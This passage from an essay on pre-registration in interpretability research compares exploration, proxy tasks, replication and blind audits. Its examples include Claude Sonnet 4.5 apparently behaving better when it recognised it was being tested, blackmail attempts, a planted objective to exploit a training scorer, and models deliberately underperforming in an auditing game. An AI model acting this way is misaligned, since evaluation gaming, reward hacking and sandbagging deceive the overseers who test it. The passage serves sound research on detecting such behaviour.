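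These are good reasons not to treat registration as a mark of quality. But such a correction requires a known search procedure. Holländer and colleagues could calculate theirs because they knew the range of cutoffs searched. A team that has explored by trial and error usually can't list every analysis it would have tried if the data had been different. Testing a fixed plan on new data removes the need for that calculation. A team that notices a mistake in its plan before seeing the new data can amend the plan, as Sion did with the chance level.

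Registration can't supply a theory either, but writing the plan may show a team that it lacks one. A team that believes a direction "represents harm" has to work out what this predicts and what result would count against it. If it can't, it has found a problem with the theory before using any data.

### Whether registration discourages discovery

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, by Søgaard and colleagues, is a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic cites a 2019 study which found that a multilingual version of BERT could apply what it had learned in one language to another, even one with a different script, and did this best when the two languages had similar structures. The sceptic argues that the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which of these patterns would matter, and that if conferences favour registered papers, supervisors will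 encourage students to ask questions with predictable answers. The supporter replies that exploratory work wouldn't have to register, and would welcome some bias towards confirmatory work. This reply answers the worry only if reviewers accept exploratory papers as readily as confirmatory ones.

The sceptic also argues that freedom to change a hypothesis can keep researchers honest. Suppose two researchers, Ann and Bob, both expect the same training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique is better and reports that result, but claims she expected it. Bob keeps trying datasets until the technique he favours wins. Ann's paper is more useful than Bob's, but it would have been just as useful if she had labelled the result exploratory, as the supporter suggests.

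Registering after looking at the data is harder to prevent. The dialogue imagines Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses, that the brain is the seat of thought and that the heart is the seat of compassion. He looks at the soldiers, sees that only the first hypothesis fits, and registers it. The test will then almost certainly succeed, and nobody hears about the other hypothesis. The supporter proposes registering before anyone collects the data. The sceptic objects that most language research reuses existing datasets, so under this rule each dataset could support only one registered study.

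This objection is weaker in interpretability, where a team can often write new prompts in days. But a dishonest team can still run the test privately on the new prompts before registering it, in which case the new prompts at most make its paper look more rigorous.

### Progress checked against tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, argues for exploration without registration. The team recommends following curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. Researchers who can't find one should usually move on.

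The team's work on sparse autoencoders is an example of what it hopes to avoid. In the first half of 2024, it measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations, and it learned little about whether they were useful. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The reason Nanda gives in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is that researchers find it very easy to fool themselves, which advocates of pre-registration would recognise.

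Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They had started the project because they were curious what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. A registered plan would not have helped at that stage, because they didn't yet know what to predict.

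Proxy tasks can replace internal measures of success that have no known link to safety, such as reconstruction accuracy. They can also make disputes over how to label a vector less important. If steering along a vector changes how often a model attempts blackmail, the vector matters even if researchers have misunderstood what it represents.

But researchers can still choose a proxy task to suit their finding, and the team explicitly allows this. As with layers, a useless idea will eventually seem to succeed if researchers try it on enough tasks. The team also warns against optimising too hard for one task. For example, a lie detector that responds only to open admissions of lying could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

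A model can also pass a task for the wrong reason. The direction that Anthropic subtracted might have contained something related to misalignment, so that removing it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but the 8% figure isn't enough to tell whether it did.

Exploration and pre-registration are easy to combine. A team can explore freely, choose a task that its idea seems to help with, and then fix the task, measure and threshold before trying new prompts or another model. Google DeepMind already accepts "intervention X will have effect Y" as a proxy task. A prediction of this form becomes a confirmatory test if it is dated, has a threshold and is tested on unseen data.

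### Replication and blind audits

Other safeguards can expose errors that a registered plan would simply repeat.

| Safeguard | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration with new data | An analysis or threshold chosen to suit the result | A coding error, or a measure of the wrong thing |
| Independent replication | Luck, and quirks of one team's data or code | A flaw that both studies share |
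| Multiverse report | A conclusion that depends on one analytic choice | Luck in the data that every specification uses |
| Proxy task | A finding with no practical consequence | A task chosen to suit the finding |
| Blind audit | A method that can't find a known answer | Differences between planted and natural objectives |

Replication works even if the original team kept no record of what it tried. Researchers recently repeated tests of 274 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences and found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 (55%). The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, though some drop was inevitable because they repeated only positive results. In interpretability, a replication needs new prompts, and preferably new code, because rerunning the original code on the original prompts shows only that the calculation is repeatable.

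Replicators also have to choose a threshold. In the same project, thirteen ways of judging whether a replication succeeded gave success rates from 29% to 75%. A replication team that picks one of these after seeing its results has as much freedom as the original team had.

Smith, Zheng and Gelman (2022), in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, propose a graded measure instead of a pass or fail. They fit a model to the original data and compare its errors on the new data with its errors on held-out parts of the original data. Suppose a deception probe misclassifies 12% of held-out conversations from the original study and 30% of conversations from the replication. The difference, 18 percentage points, measures how much worse the probe does on the new data. A developer deciding whether to use the probe would still need to set a maximum acceptable difference.

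Blind audits test a method on a model in which another team has planted a hidden property. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth that could only send prompts did not. Because another team already knew the answer, the auditors couldn't redefine success to fit what they found. A registered plan gives weaker protection against a persuasive but false explanation, because a team can register a strict threshold for a measure that doesn't reflect whether the explanation is true.

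Google DeepMind admires the exercise but notes that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not find an objective that a model had developed on its own.

An audit can't measure false alarms if every model in it is hiding abilities. The UK AI Security Institute addressed this in an auditing game it reported in December 2025. One team trained five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did but couldn't do so reliably. Further training on a correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

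### When registration is worth the cost

The value of a fixed plan depends partly on how many of a team's ideas are wrong. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time, and its false-positive rate is 5% with a fixed plan and 40% without one. The 40% figure is roughly what Altman reported for cutoffs chosen from the data.

| Share of tested ideas that are right | Share of passes that are right, fixed plan | Share of passes that are right, no plan |
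|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 18% |
| 50% | 94% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

A team that has screened hundreds of doubtful features therefore gains much more from a plan than one that is checking a well-established effect.

Registration isn't worth the effort while a team is still deciding what to measure, because the team would have to amend the plan every few days. It also adds little when anyone can check the claim in an afternoon, such as the claim that removing a published direction stops a named open model from refusing. If no feasible sample would give the test reasonable statistical power, or if the team has already seen all the data it can get, it should skip registration and call the work exploratory.

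Pre-registration is easiest to justify when a developer will rely on the result, for instance to decide whether a deception monitor is good enough to use. It is also easier to justify when the model is closed, because outsiders can't repeat the test but can still compare a public plan with the published results.
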